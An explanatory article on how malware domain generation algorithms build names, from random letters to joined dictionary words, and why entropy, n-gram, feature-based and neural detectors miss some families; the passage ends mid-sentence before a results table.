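# Malware domain names that imitate benign ones, and how detectors fail on them

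## How generated domain names work and how detectors judge them

A domain generation algorithm (DGA) computes many domain names from a shared starting value. Malware uses one to contact its operator. The infected machine and the operator run the same algorithm and get the same list, and the machine connects to whichever name the operator has registered. The technique became widely known in 2008 through the malware families Kraken and Conficker. Early generated names mostly looked like random letters, and researchers built classifiers to recognise them. Some later malware generates pronounceable strings or joins dictionary words, so its names resemble those of ordinary websites.

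### From a name to a server

A domain name such as en.wikipedia.org is a series of labels separated by dots, running from the specific to the general. The ending, org, is a public suffix, under which people can register names directly. Some public suffixes, such as co.uk, have two labels, and the Mozilla Foundation maintains a list of more than 11,000 suffixes. The label just before the suffix, here "wikipedia", is the part that someone must register. Researchers call this registrable name the e2LD, for effective second-level domain. Its owner can freely add further labels in front, such as "en". *FANCI* (Schüppen, Teubert and colleagues, 2018) leaves the suffix out of many of its measurements, because malware has to choose from the same official suffixes as everyone else.

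Computers reach one another by numeric addresses, and the domain name system (DNS) translates domain names into those addresses. A machine sends a name to a DNS server and gets back an address, or the reply NXDOMAIN if the name does not exist.

Malware gets its instructions from a command-and-control server run by its operator. If the server's address is written into the malware's code, an analyst can find it and have it blocked. A domain generation algorithm (DGA) removes the need for a fixed address. *Detecting DGA domains with recurrent neural networks and side information* (Curtin, Gardner and colleagues, 2018) describes how the infected machine computes a domain name and looks it up. If the reply is NXDOMAIN, meaning that the name doesn't exist, the machine computes another. When a lookup succeeds, it assumes the address it received is the right server and connects. If the connection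 fails, it goes back to computing names. *Dynamic Resolution*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attackers' techniques, includes this loop as a fallback for malware that has lost contact with its main server. *A Comprehensive Measurement Study of Domain Generating Malware* (Plohmann, Yakdan and colleagues, 2016) reports that several newer botnets (networks of infected machines under one operator) use it as their main channel.

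The malware and its operator must start from the same seed. The seed is often the date, so the list of names changes daily and the operator can work out next week's names today. Curtin and colleagues list other seeds, including a number built into one batch of malware and the text of a public document such as the US Declaration of Independence. An analyst who has recovered the procedure and a predictable seed can also compute future names. This does not work against the Bedep family, because its seeds are currency exchange rates that nobody knows until they are published.

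The operator still has the advantage. The third version of Conficker generated 50,000 names a day, and each infected machine tried 500 of them. An operator who registered just one name had a 1 in 100 chance of reaching a given machine that day, while a defender who wanted to cut off every machine had to deal with all 50,000 names every day. *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* (Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues, 2020) describes a real attempt to do this. Avalanche was a hosting service for criminals that supported 21 malware families until authorities from 30 countries dismantled it in 2016. To stop it from coming back, the authorities processed more than 4.3 million generated names over four yearly rounds, although the operators would have needed only one.

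Ready-made blocklists miss many generated domain names. *Predicting Domain Generation Algorithms with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Woodbridge, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) cites a review in which public lists contained less than 1.2% of the generated names examined. Commercial lists varied by malware family, covering from none of a family's names to 99.5%. This is why there is interest in classifiers, which can judge a name that nobody has listed.

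The search for a live name leaves a trace because nearly every lookup fails, but a failed lookup is weak evidence by itself. People mistype addresses, devices keep looking up servers that have gone, and, as Schüppen and colleagues point out, Google's Chrome browser deliberately looks up random strings to test whether the local network tampers with DNS replies. One of their examples of a harmless failed lookup is "wfnfhde". *Dial "N" for NXDomain* counts more than 146 billion different non-existent names that DNS users looked up between 2014 and 2022. Some 91 million of those had once been registered, and the study identifies 2.8 million of that group as products of DGAs.

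### Error rates and test data

A name-only classifier takes the text of a single domain name and returns a verdict, usually by way of a score between 0 for benign and 1 for generated. Papers call such a classifier context-less, as opposed to context-aware detectors, which also use information such as a machine's other lookups. Whoever runs the classifier sets a threshold, and names that score above it count as malicious. Three rates describe the result:

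$$\text{TPR}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{FNR}=\frac{FN}{TP+FN}=1-\text{TPR},\qquad \text{FPR}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Here TP (true positives) is the number of malicious names the classifier flags, and FN (false negatives) is the number it misses. FP (false positives) is the number of benign names it flags, and TN (true negatives) is the number it passes. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious names flagged, the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share missed, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign names flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both the TPR and the FPR, so neither rate is very informative without the other. Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024), in *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, put the state of the art at a TPR of 99.98% with an FPR of 0.15%.

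Even an FPR that small can produce many false alarms. FANCI, the classifier of Schüppen and colleagues, had an FPR of about 0.25% on names from the network of RWTH Aachen University. That network recorded 35.8 million distinct non-existent names in one month, so roughly 88,000 of them would be false alarms at that rate. Filtering out popular domains and names common on the local network removed up to 90% of the false alarms in a sample, but even a 90% reduction would leave thousands a month.

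All these rates depend on labels, and the malicious labels are more reliable than the benign ones. The usual source of malicious labels is DGArchive, a collection at the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE. Its maintainers reverse-engineer malware, reimplement its DGA and compute the names it will produce, so each name in the collection follows from the code and the seed. Plohmann and colleagues described this method for 43 families and variants. According to *DRIFT* (Lee, Jung and Jeong, 2026), the collection held 151 families by 2026, with dates attached to each name. Other researchers pool public reimplementations of DGAs. Casino, Lykousas and colleagues (2020) assembled 95 million names from 105 families this way in *Intercepting Hail Hydra*. They also warn against testing on only a few easy families. Some families, for example, produce only hexadecimal strings of a fixed length,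 which a one-line rule can separate from benign names almost perfectly.

Researchers have mostly taken benign names from Alexa's ranking of the million most visited websites, which was discontinued in 2022, or from Tranco, which combines several rankings to make manipulation harder. They assume that the names on these lists are benign. Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues (2018), in *Tranco*, checked four rankings on one day in May 2018 against Google Safe Browsing, the service behind the warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Google had flagged 547 names on Alexa's list and 2,162 on the one published by the company Majestic. A single web request was enough to push a site into Alexa's top million. Wong and Hastings (2026), in *Gravity Falls*, say they treat such lists as "generally benign" and accept the risk.

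This hardly matters for an FPR of 1%. But some papers report FPRs of 1 in 10,000, and 547 in a million is more than 5 in 10,000, so the mislabeled names in the benign set could outnumber the false positives being measured. The real overlap is probably smaller, because a phishing site need not have a generated name. A second weakness seems more serious, which is that the lists contain names people chose to be memorable, whereas a detector on a real network must also classify names that come from typing errors, printers and Chrome's random probes.

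Recorded NXDOMAIN traffic supplies benign names that do not resolve. Schüppen and colleagues recorded 31 days of it at RWTH Aachen and obtained another two months from Siemens's internal network. They removed every name that appeared in DGArchive and treated the rest as benign. Some of these may have been malicious, because this step would have missed names from any DGA that DGArchive lacked. They found ten such DGAs when they ran FANCI on live traffic.

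### Entropy and length rules

Random letters are spread more evenly than the letters of ordinary words, and Shannon entropy puts a number on the spread. For a name $x$ it is

$$H(x) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the name's characters that are the character $c$. The unit is bits per character. If the name has $L$ characters and $c$ occurs $n_c$ times, then $p_c = n_c/L$, and the formula becomes

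$$H(x) = \log_2 L - \frac{1}{L}\sum_c n_c \log_2 n_c$$

which is easier to work by hand and shows what the measure depends on: the length of the name and how often its characters repeat. Take the generated name sgxyfixkhuark. It has 13 letters, so the first term is 3.70. The letters x and k occur twice and each contributes 2 to the sum; letters that occur once contribute nothing. The entropy is 3.70 − 4/13, or 3.39. For "wikipedia" the first term is $\log_2 9 = 3.17$, the three i's take off 0.53, and 2.64 remains.

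| Registrable name | Origin | Length | Repeated letters | Entropy (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sgxyfixkhuark | generated | 13 | x, k twice | 3.39 |
| heavenshake | generated | 11 | e three times; h, a twice | 2.66 |
| vutotoid | generated | 8 | t, o twice | 2.50 |
| wikipedia | benign | 9 | i three times | 2.64 |
| hexieshaanxi | benign | 12 | h, e, x, i, a twice | 2.75 |

A threshold of 3 bits flags only sgxyfixkhuark. The threshold must drop below 2.66 bits to catch heavenshake, but it then also flags hexieshaanxi, which Lee and colleagues identify as a legitimate Chinese domain. It must drop below 2.50 bits to catch vutotoid, at which point it flags every name in the table.

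The rule also doesn't reliably catch random letters. Conficker produced xobxceagb, which is plainly gibberish but scores only 2.73, slightly less than hexieshaanxi. It has nine letters, and no name of that length can score above 3.17. Longer names can score higher even when they are made of real words. One of MITRE ATT&CK's examples of joined words, cityjulydish, scores 3.25 because it has twelve letters and only two of them repeat.

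Curtin and colleagues found the same across whole families. Conficker's random names averaged 3.21 bits of entropy, while those of Matsnu, which strings English words together, averaged 3.76. Over all their families, they saw no serious correlation between entropy and resemblance to English. *Exploiting Statistical and Structural Features for the Detection of Domain Generation Algorithms* (2019), however, gives low entropy as one reason word-based names succeed. That may hold for short combinations, but Matsnu's names run to about thirty characters, and long names can contain many different letters, which raises their entropy.

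Entropy also ignores the order of letters. The malware family VolatileCedar permutes the letters of one base name, getadobeflashplayer, to produce variants such as egtadobeflashplayer. These variants all have the same entropy, as would an unpronounceable arrangement of the same letters.

Practical tools add further rules. Exp0se, one of the detectors Wong and Hastings tested, combines entropy with thresholds for the number of consonants and the length of the name, and tends to overlook short names. Entropy figures from different tools are not always comparable. In their own entropy test, Wong and Hastings took the letter probabilities from Alexa's top 100,000 names instead of from the name being tested, which gives a different number for the same string.

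### N-gram scores and hand-made features

Order comes back in with n-grams, runs of n consecutive characters. The simplest version counts how often each pair of adjacent letters occurs in English text, then looks up the pairs in a domain name and estimates how probable the whole is. *Malware distributions and graph structure of the Web* (2017) uses such a table and reports that it separates normal from generated names well. (Confusingly, the paper calls the score "domain name entropy", though it is a different quantity from the one above.)

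A pair score does somewhat better than entropy on the five names in the table. Pairs like gx and xk are rare in English, so sgxyfixkhuark stands out at any length. But every pair in heavenshake is common, and vutotoid has few unusual pairs because it mostly alternates consonants and vowels. The score also works poorly on hexieshaanxi, because aa, nx and xi are normal in romanised Chinese but unusual in English. An n-gram score measures distance from a reference text, and a benign name in another language can be as far from that text as a generated one.

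Some scores measure how much of a name is made up of whwords or large pieces of them. Woodbridge and colleagues describe the share of a name's characters that belong to meaningful words, which is 1 for "facebook" and 0.5 for "face1234". Curtin and colleagues' smashword score compares runs of three to five characters with an English dictionary and gives more weight to runs that occur in many dictionary words. The average is 20 for Conficker, 153 for Suppobox, which joins two words, and 333 for Matsnu. These figures are too large for the printed formula, which divides by the number of runs in the name. They are probably undivided totals, which would mean that long names score high partly because they are long. The order is still sensible, and Curtin and colleagues use it as a scale of difficulty for detectors. A high score is not enough to flag a name as malicious, since *Exploiting Statistical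 and Structural Features for the Detection of Domain Generation Algorithms* cites a count in which more than two thirds of the names on a top-sites list contain an English word.

FANCI computes 21 features from each name, each of them weak evidence on its own. Twelve describe structure (such as length, number of labels, and whether the name contains an IP address), seven describe the characters (such as the share of vowels or digits and runs of consonants), and two are statistical, including entropy. A random forest then classifies the name by majority vote of its trees, each of which applies a sequence of tests to the features to reach "benign" or "malicious".

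Schüppen and colleagues list the features of two names, one benign and one malicious. The benign bnxd.rwth-aachen.de has a smaller share of vowels than the malicious dekh1her76avy0qnelivijwd1.ddns.net (21% of characters against 30%) and a larger share of consecutive consonants (67% against 36%), so it looks more suspicious on those two features alone. The malicious name is distinguished by its length, its digits and its 18 different characters, against 12 in the benign name. A forest does better than a single rule because it can learn how the features matter in combination.

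FANCI detected 99.8% of generated names when trained on a mixture of 59 families. When the researchers withheld one family at a time from training and tested on it, FANCI detected an average of 96.4% of the withheld family's names, and the results for 55 of the 59 families were close to the original ones. A random forest trained at RWTH Aachen also worked at Siemens, but its false positive rate there was 0.87%, twice that of a forest trained on Siemens's own data.

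FANCI's features don't depend on any particular language, which helps with names like hexieshaanxi but also means that FANCI cannot recognise words. Even its n-gram feature only summarises how often character sequences recur within a name, not which sequences they are. Replacing each vowel in a name with another vowel and each consonant with another consonant would destroy the words but leave nearly all the features unchanged.

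### Neural networks that read characters

Woodbridge and colleagues argue that hand-made features take experts time to devise, and that a malware author who knows the features can design names to evade detection. In 2016, they instead introduced the first detector of generated names to use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which learns its own features from examples.

The network processes the name one character at a time. The first layer turns each character into a list of 128 numbers, which are adjusted during training so that characters with similar roles can get similar lists. The LSTM layer keeps an internal state and updates it with every character. Learned multipliers called "gates" control how much of the old state is kept, how much of the new character is added, and how much of the result passes to the next layer. After the last character, a final layer converts the state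 into a score between 0 and 1. Because the state carries over from one character to the next, the network can connect letters that are far apart, which a table of adjacent pairs cannot do.

Woodbridge and colleagues trained an LSTM on a million domain names from Alexa's list of popular websites and about 750,000 generated names from 30 malware families. At a threshold that caught 90% of generated names, the LSTM wrongly flagged 1 benign name in 10,000. A simpler statistical model, logistic regression on pairs of letters, wrongly flagged 1 in 550 at the same detection rate. All the benign names came from the Alexa list, so these error rates describe popular websites and may not carry over to failed lookups.

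A second test clearly showed that detectors that learn from examples depend on their training data. The researchers left ten families out of training altogether. Averaged over the ten, the LSTM caught 64% of the names, and a random forest on hand-made features caught 74%. The researchers fairly object that experts had designed those features with known families in mind, so in a sense the forest already had information about the ten.

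Convolutional networks slide many small filters along the characters of a name, and each filter responds to some short pattern wherever it occurs. The network therefore works rather like an n-gram table whose entries are learned in training. A large convolutional network built for ordinary text fitted the domain names in its training set too closely to do well on new ones (overfitting). According to *Making Use of NXt to Nothing* (2020), Yu and colleagues reduced it to two layers of 128 filters. This smaller network became a standard point of comparison. *Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers* (2020), for example, compares it with FANCI and an LSTM. Researchers later added residual networks, whose shortcuts between layers make deeper networks easier to train.

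Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, process all pieces of a name together instead of reading it from left to right. For each piece, they compute how much weight to give every other piece when interpreting it. A piece can be a single character, as in most detectors, or a longer fragment. Lee and colleagues argue that single characters work well for random strings but poorly for joined words, where the meaningful unit is longer. Their detector therefore runs two transformers side by side, one on characters and one on fragments.

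Better analysis of the name itself does not help a classifier when a generated name matches a benign one. In March 2018, one of the names that the Nymaim malware family's DGA generated for a single day had "arbres", French for "trees", as its registrable part. Le Pochat and colleagues cite it as a short generated name with a high chance of colliding with a benign one. Such collisions are common among generated names that have been registered. Investigators sorted 2,542 of these for the 2017 round of the Avalanche takedown and found that 1,397 had benign owners. A classifier that uses only the name must give "arbres" the same score whether a nursery or a criminal registered it.

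## What reverse-engineered malware shows: from random letters to words

### Recovering an algorithm from a sample

To list the names a DGA will produce, an analyst must first extract the algorithm from a malware sample, and malware authors make this difficult. According to *Automatic Extraction of Domain Name Generation Algorithms from Current Malware*, by Barabosch, Wichmann and colleagues, at least 80% of samples use a packer. A packer compresses or encrypts a program, which unpacks itself in memory when it runs.

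The researchers run the sample in an isolated environment until it calls a Windows function that contacts the network. They copy its memory at that moment, because the program should have unpacked itself by then. The call includes a finished domain name, which they trace back through the instructions that set or changed it until they reach the value it started from, such as the date. The functions along this path contain the DGA. The researchers tried this on only two pieces of malware, so they showed that it can work but not how often it does.

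Geffner's *End-to-End Analysis of a Domain Generating Algorithm Malware Family* describes a case that took more manual work. In February 2013, a US financial firm sent a suspicious email attachment to the security company CrowdStrike. The malware's author had mixed junk instructions into more than a thousand functions. CrowdStrike wrote a tool that keeps only the instructions connected to a function's inputs, outputs or shared data. The tool cut one function's flow chart from 117 blocks to 71. The readable code included a DGA that joins two English words and adds .net, giving names such as nightstream.net and quietsoldier.net. Other researchers call this family Suppobox.

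An analyst can test a recovered DGA because it predicts which domain names infected machines will contact. CrowdStrike took control of five names that the algorithm would produce, one for each of five days in March 2013, and pointed them at its own server. The server received nearly 15,000 requests from 1,170 internet addresses. A second check is to count the names the algorithm can produce. The malware's 384 words could form 147,456 ordered pairs, but Geffner worked out from the code that it can produce only 32,768 of them. In *DGArchive*, a conference talk about the collection, Plohmann (2015) counted 98,304 Suppobox names from three different seeds, exactly three times Geffner's figure.

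For most families, then, the list of names is certain. Of the 40 that Plohmann compared, 22 produce new names as the date changes and 16 always produce the same ones. The other two, Torpig and Bedep, have seeds that nobody can predict. Different families also hardly ever produce the same name. Excluding Conficker, Plohmann found one overlap, wttttf.net, in about 18.5 million names, so a match in the archive nearly always identifies a single family. A name that merely looks generated is much weaker evidence. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described scam domains that resemble the output of word-based DGAs, but the resemblance doesn't establish that anyone computed them from a seed.

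Recovered code gives much less evidence of why its author wrote it that way. Seven of Plohmann's families, including Cryptolocker, use only 25 of the 26 letters. Either a common programming mistake or a deliberate choice would explain the missing letter. Plohmann's note on these shortened alphabets reads "Not sure if intentional or bugs".

### Four ways to build a name

Plohmann and colleagues published the full measurement study at the USENIX Security conference in 2016. They computed the names and looked up the registration history of more than 18 million of them. Later papers, such as *Hydras and IPFS* (2019), repeat their division of DGAs into four types. The counts below come from Plohmann's talk, which covered 40 families.

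| Type | How it builds a name | Example | Families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | computes a series of numbers and turns them into characters | vlbqryjd.com (DirCrypt) | 34 |
| Wordlist | joins words from a list | termacceptyear.com (Matsnu) | 3 |
| Hash | writes out the result of a hash function, which scrambles its input into a number of fixed length | b83ed4877eec1997fcc39b7ae590007a.info (Bamital) | 2 |
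| Permutation | rearranges the letters of a starting name | dotnetexplorer.info (VolatileCedar) | 1 |

The three wordlist families were Gozi, Matsnu and Suppobox. All the others were character-based. These types describe how the code works, so names from a character-based family don't necessarily look random. An arithmetic procedure, for example, can produce names that are easy to pronounce.

Registration records may be the best evidence that joined words resemble ordinary domain names. Plohmann found 9,646 generated names that somebody had registered before the malware family appeared. Of these, 8,726 (90%) came from the three wordlist families, which had produced only about 0.6% of all the names he checked. For Suppobox alone, 8,434 of the 11,338 registered names already had an owner when the malware appeared. People with no connection to the malware had chosen the same pairs of words.

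Of the 920 remaining names, 856 were only five or six characters long, a length at which chance collisions are likely. The other 64 were longer and came from character-based families. They included veterans.kz, which contains a real word that a DGA generated by accident, and the pronounceable kankanana.com.

### Random letters and pronounceable strings

The earliest case in Plohmann's chronology is Sality, which in February 2006 generated only subdomains. Someone uploaded a Kraken sample to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal in July 2007, and the first public description of its DGA followed in April 2008. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and generated random strings such as xobxceagb.

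Many later malware families did the same. An early version of the ransomware Cryptolocker generated names such as intgmxdeadnxuyla.com, and Plohmann's 2015 example from Nymaim is pcxeyx.biz. *DeepDGA* (2016) groups Cryptolocker with Ramnit and Dyre as simple character-based DGAs.

Pronounceable names need a little more structure. Simda, also in Plohmann's 2015 collection, produced puvywup.com, gahyfow.com and lyryxen.com, which alternate consonants and vowels if y counts as a vowel. *DeepDGA* gives hakueshoubar.ddns.net as an example from the Symmi family. Plohmann lists that family as Mewsei, and his notes on its alphabet indicate that the code picks vowels and consonants separately. The malware's author therefore meant the names to be pronounceable, whereas kankanana.com could have come out that way by luck.

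Gazavat joins two invented words with a hyphen. Lee and colleagues quote osizi-deguq and elanat-amys, and observe that their detector places such names close to benign ones like qinza-nagano. The invented words mean nothing in English, but neither do many brand names or romanized place names.

Kraken is sometimes also listed among the pronounceable families, which would mean that readable names were there from the very beginning. But Schüppen and colleagues describe its names as completely random in appearance, like those of Corebot and Torpig. Kraken had more than one version, and a description of one may not fit another, so it is poor evidence for whether readable names appeared that early.

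### Joined words

Suppobox is the earliest of the three wordlist families with a firm date, February 2013. Geffner ties it to a criminal campaign that had been running for at least six years, though the campaign may well be older than the word list. The list contains the misspelling "eearly" as well as "early", which led to the registered name weathereearly.net.

The Gozi names date from 2014. Bitdefender's *Tracking Rovnix* describes a DGA that takes words from public documents, including the US Declaration of Independence and a software licence, and joins whole words or their first halves into names of 12 to 23 characters. Bitdefender published the names with their endings removed, but the visible parts include "operation", "taxes" and the less convincing "dissour". The DGA produced at most 40 names a year, far fewer than Conficker produced in a day. The botnet was still large. When Bitdefender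 took over one of the names, it counted 129,754 infections, mostly in the United Kingdom.

Matsnu is the best-known case. Researchers at the security company Seculert noticed a new variant in June 2014 and published their analysis that November. According to Threatpost's *Matsnu Botnet DGA Discovers Power of Words*, the malware carried a list of more than 1,300 nouns and verbs and combined them in a noun-verb-noun-verb pattern to form 24-character phrases. BetaNews' *DGA malware evolves to get past security solutions* (2014) adds that the operator could set how many names to generate each day and how many days to keep using old ones. Researchers took over a Matsnu server and found that about 9,000 infected machines contacted it each day, most of them belonging to German speakers.

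The figure of 24 characters doesn't fit every published Matsnu name. Plohmann's example, termacceptyear, has three words and 14 letters, while the names that Curtin and colleagues studied ran to about 30 characters. The figure probably describes the variant Seculert analyzed, or an upper limit in that variant. The alternation of nouns and verbs is more distinctive than the length, because it gives many names the rough shape of a sentence.

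Nymaim2 joins two words with a hyphen. Lee and colleagues, who include it in their nine-year data, give the examples runtime-incorrect and remedies-nude. Each word is ordinary and correctly spelled, but the pairs make little sense because the malware picks words at random from a list. The same is true of Suppobox's heardstrong.net and withinshould.net.

### Have generated names become more readable?

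Conficker used random strings more than four years before CrowdStrike received the Suppobox sample, and families with readable domain names have kept appearing since. The common account that detectors learned to recognise random letters and malware then evolved towards words is therefore partly right. But "evolved" could mean that existing families changed their algorithms or that new families increasingly use words, and the evidence for each is different.

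Nymaim is the clearest example of change within a family, if Nymaim2 is its successor, as DGArchive's label suggests. The older algorithm generated names such as pcxeyx.biz, and the newer one generates names such as runtime-incorrect. Matsnu is a less clear example. Threatpost reports that the botnet had deployed a new DGA but does not describe an earlier one, so Matsnu may have switched from fixed addresses to a DGA rather than from random letters to words.

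Several families changed their DGAs without adopting words. Murofet, Pykspa, Pushdo and Gameover Zeus each appear in Plohmann's list in two versions, and all eight versions are arithmetic. Some of the later versions may have generated domain names that were easier to pronounce, but the classification wouldn't show this.

Inconsistent malware names can also make a family seem to have changed its algorithm when it hasn't. Bitdefender uses the name Rovnix for the malware whose domain names use words from the Declaration of Independence, and notes that other companies call it Gozi, Ursnif or Papras. Plohmann lists this malware under Gozi and has a separate entry for Rovnix, whose domain names mix letters with digits. Anyone who matched the two accounts by malware name would conclude that Rovnix had switched from random strings to words, although the accounts describe two different algorithms.

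The arrival of new families is easier to count. In the 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, 133 of 148 DGArchive families are character-based and 15 are word-based:

| Source | Families | Word-based | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plohmann, 2015 | 40 | 3 | 7.5% |
| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | 148 | 15 | 10.1% |

This increase is small and based on few families. One more word-based family in 2015 would have made the earlier share 10%. *Hacker Tactics Part 1*, an undated post by the security company Anomali, puts the share at about 5%, which suggests that the figure also depends on whose collection one counts.

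Random-looking DGAs remain in use. Lee and colleagues trained their detector on domain names from 2017 to 2019 that came from 65 families, and another 83 families appear only in the data for 2020 to 2025. At least 68 of those 83 are character-based, because the full collection has only 15 word-based families. Character-based names in the full collection include de130b71 from DarkWatchman and cmid1s1zeiu from Bumblebee, which look no more like ordinary names than Conficker's did.

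Some of the later families in this dataset may be older than their dates suggest. The cumulative number of families rises from 58 in 2017 to 81 in 2023, then jumps to 148 in 2024, but the number of generated names grew only slightly more in 2024 than in 2023. This looks more like an update to the archive than 67 new families of malware. The count doesn't rise in 2025, so the dataset has no new families from that year for testing whether the newest DGAs prefer words.

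These collections may also contain too few word-based families. Plohmann searched for unknown DGAs in the lookups from more than 1.2 million test runs of malware. After removing popular domain names and ones already in the archive, he scored the rest by n-gram frequency, entropy, length and whether the name existed. Most of these measures gave higher scores to random-looking names, so the search was more likely to miss a family that joined common words, especially if it generated only a few names. Analysts also find families by taking apart samples, as CrowdStrike did, so the size of the effect is unknown.

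The character-based class also includes some families with readable domain names. Gazavat and Simda generate pronounceable names, and Prometei's names start with the same readable string, as in xinchaoagcddf and xinchaobhcdeg. The figure of 133 therefore includes families whose names don't look random, and nobody has published a comparable count of families with pronounceable names.

According to Anomali, one reason random letters persist is that joined words often match domains that somebody already owns. Plohmann's registration records support this. An operator can't use a name that belongs to somebody else, and infected machines that try it contact a stranger's website. Random strings of ten or more letters almost never match an existing domain. But these collisions also help the operator, because a defender who blocked every name on a word-based list would cut off legitimate sites.

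### What the authors intended

Most published explanations of why malware uses a DGA don't concern how the names look. Geffner mentions evading blacklists, changing domains quickly and keeping analysts from predicting the next server. Check Point's *Matsnu*, which analyses the same malware that Seculert studied, also presents the DGA as protection against blacklisting and shutdowns. Random letters would serve all these purposes and be easier to program than phrases.

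Aviv Raff, Seculert's chief technology officer, made the strongest claim about why malware authors chose words. He told Threatpost that existing products could detect meaningless names and that some malware authors had "figured it out" and used words to get past them. Raff knew the code, but he was inferring the motive. He also said that a person looking at such a name would take it for a legitimate one, so the same names could serve two different aims, fooling a classifier and fooling a network administrator.

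Still, Matsnu's design strongly suggests that its programmer wanted the names to read like language. Sorting words into nouns and verbs and alternating them was unnecessary if the goal was only to produce many different strings. Symmi's separate handling of vowels and consonants suggests a similar intent, but only to make the names pronounceable.

Gozi's use of words is less clearly a disguise. Bitdefender notes that the documents Gozi takes its words from are very unlikely to change, which matters because every infected machine must produce the same word list. Public documents may simply have been a convenient source. The algorithm also cuts some words in half, which makes the names less convincing and would be an odd choice if disguise were the main aim.

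The best evidence that Suppobox's domains were disguised is the websites on them. CrowdStrike found 20 active domains in two weeks of monitoring, and ten of them displayed pages for a supposed Hungarian company, with a logo and photographs taken from real Greek businesses. Whoever set up these pages wanted the domains to look legitimate to human visitors. The names were plausibly meant to help, but the pages don't prove this, because a fake company page can be put on any domain.

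Suppobox, Gozi and Matsnu were all generating domain names from words by 2014, two years before Woodbridge and colleagues published their LSTM detector, so the malware's developers can't have been responding to neural networks of that kind. They could have been responding to statistical detectors, since Geffner cites research from 2010 on recognising generated names by their text.

Later papers often state the motive more firmly than this evidence allows. *Hydras and IPFS* presents word lists as a way to overcome the weaknesses of earlier DGAs. Lee and colleagues describe individual names as "appearing designed" to evade detection, but elsewhere they refer to new families "designed for detection evasion" without that qualification. Abbink and Doerr, in *Popularity-Based Detection of Domain Generation Algorithms*, call a move away from random letters the "next obvious evolutionary step" for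 botnets, which is a forecast about what operators would sensibly do.

None of these works quotes a malware author on the switch from random letters to words. Without such a quote, the most persuasive evidence would be a malware family that switched soon after a detector began blocking its random names. Nymaim did switch to words, but the published examples don't show what prompted it.

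## Tests on known families: which names detectors miss

Researchers usually train a detector on most of a benchmark, a fixed collection of labelled names, and test it on the rest. Many papers report a single detection rate for all families together, which depends heavily on how many names each family has in the benchmark.

On Plohmann's 2015 collection, a detector could miss every name from the three word-based families and still have a true positive rate of about 99.4%. The LSTM of Woodbridge and colleagues caught 90% of generated names overall, but it did not score highly on Suppobox or Matsnu, according to *Real-Time Detection of Dictionary DGA Network Traffic using Deep Learning* (Highnam, Luo and colleagues, 2020).

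Giving each family equal weight helps, but the average can still hide families that a detector mostly misses. Leyva La O, Catania and Parlanti (2024), in *LLMs for Domain Generation Algorithm Detection*, tested a language model on 1,500 names from each of 54 families. The model caught 92% of the names on average and at least 95% in 41 of the families, but it caught only 40% of Qsnatch's names, 29% of Manuelita's and none of TinyNuke's. Those three families account for more than half of the names it missed.

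Splitting the names at random also makes word-based families look easier to detect than they are. Geffner found 384 words in the Suppobox sample he analysed. A training set with thousands of names from that list will contain nearly every word, so the test names are new pairs of familiar words. A detector can score well by memorising the list, but that would help little against malware that uses a different list. Researchers have to withhold word lists or whole families from training to find out whether the detector has learned anything more general.

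### Why n-gram scores fail on joined words

Torrealba Aravena, Casas and colleagues (2023), in *Not all DGAs are Born the Same*, tested a reputation score, which rates a name by how common its fragments are in benign names. They revised an existing score called RV, which depended too strongly on the length of the name, and called the new version RVP. For a name $d$ it is

$$\text{RVP}(d)=\sum_{i}\frac{n_i}{\lambda_d}\log_2\frac{N(i)}{n_i}$$

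The sum runs over every fragment $i$ of three to seven characters, where $n_i$ is the length of the fragment, $\lambda_d$ is the length of the name, and $N(i)$ is the number of times the fragment occurs in a list of benign names. If the fragment "shak" occurs 400 times in the list, it adds (4/11) × log₂ 100, or about 2.4, to the total for the eleven-letter name heavenshake. If it occurred only four times, it would add nothing. A high total means the name looks benign.

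The test used 13,500 names from each of 25 families and 337,500 names from Alexa's list. RVP did better than RV on every family but failed on Gozi, Suppobox, Nymaim and Matsnu, whose scores overlapped strongly with those of the Alexa names. The researchers class Nymaim as dictionary-based, which fits the version that DGArchive calls Nymaim2.

The name heavenshake shows why. It has 35 fragments of three to seven letters, and 16 of them lie inside "heaven" or "shake", so they also occur in benign names that use those words. The other 19 span both words. Short ones such as "nsh" are common, as in "sunshine", and only longer ones such as "avensha" are likely to be rare. But a benign name like steamcommunity also has rare fragments where its two words meet. The score measures whether a name's pieces are familiar, and both names consist of familiar pieces.

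Joined words were not RVP's only problem, as the overall detection rates show:

| Detector | Names caught at 5% FPR | Names caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| RV | 12% | 2% |
| RVP | 35% | 2% |
| RF3 | 80% | 65% |

The four word-based families supplied 16% of the malicious names, so RVP could have missed all of them and still caught 84% of the total. It caught only 35% at an FPR of 5%, so it must also have missed most of the names from the other families. This is probably because benign acronyms and foreign-language names also score low, and a threshold that avoids flagging them lets many random strings pass too. The paper describes RVP as highly accurate, but that can only be true at thresholds that produce many false alarms.

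RF3 is a random forest that combines RVP with the name's length and entropy. Length helps partly because some families, such as Emotet and Padcrypt, always generate names of the same length. The researchers trained and tested RF3 on the same 25 families, so some of its improvement may come from patterns in those families that a new one wouldn't share.

### Detectors that read words

A person who sees heavenshake may notice that the two words don't belong together. In *Inline Detection of Domain Generation Algorithms with Context-Sensitive Word Embeddings*, Koh and Rhodes (2018) tried to give a classifier the same kind of evidence. Their program removes the ending, splits the rest of the name into its most probable words, and passes them to ELMo, a language model that turns each word into a list of numbers (an embedding) that depends on the words around it. "Bow", for example, gets different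 numbers next to "arrow" than in a sentence about bowing to an audience. A small neural network then classifies the domain name using the average of its words' embeddings.

ELMo had already learned from a large body of ordinary English, and Koh and Rhodes left it unchanged. Only the small network had to learn from domain names, so it needed few examples. They trained a separate classifier for each of four families, using 14,000 benign names and between 30 and 960 generated ones, a fifth of which they set aside for validation. They then tested it on 3,000 benign names and 1,000 new names from the same family. These are the shares caught at an FPR of 0.1%:

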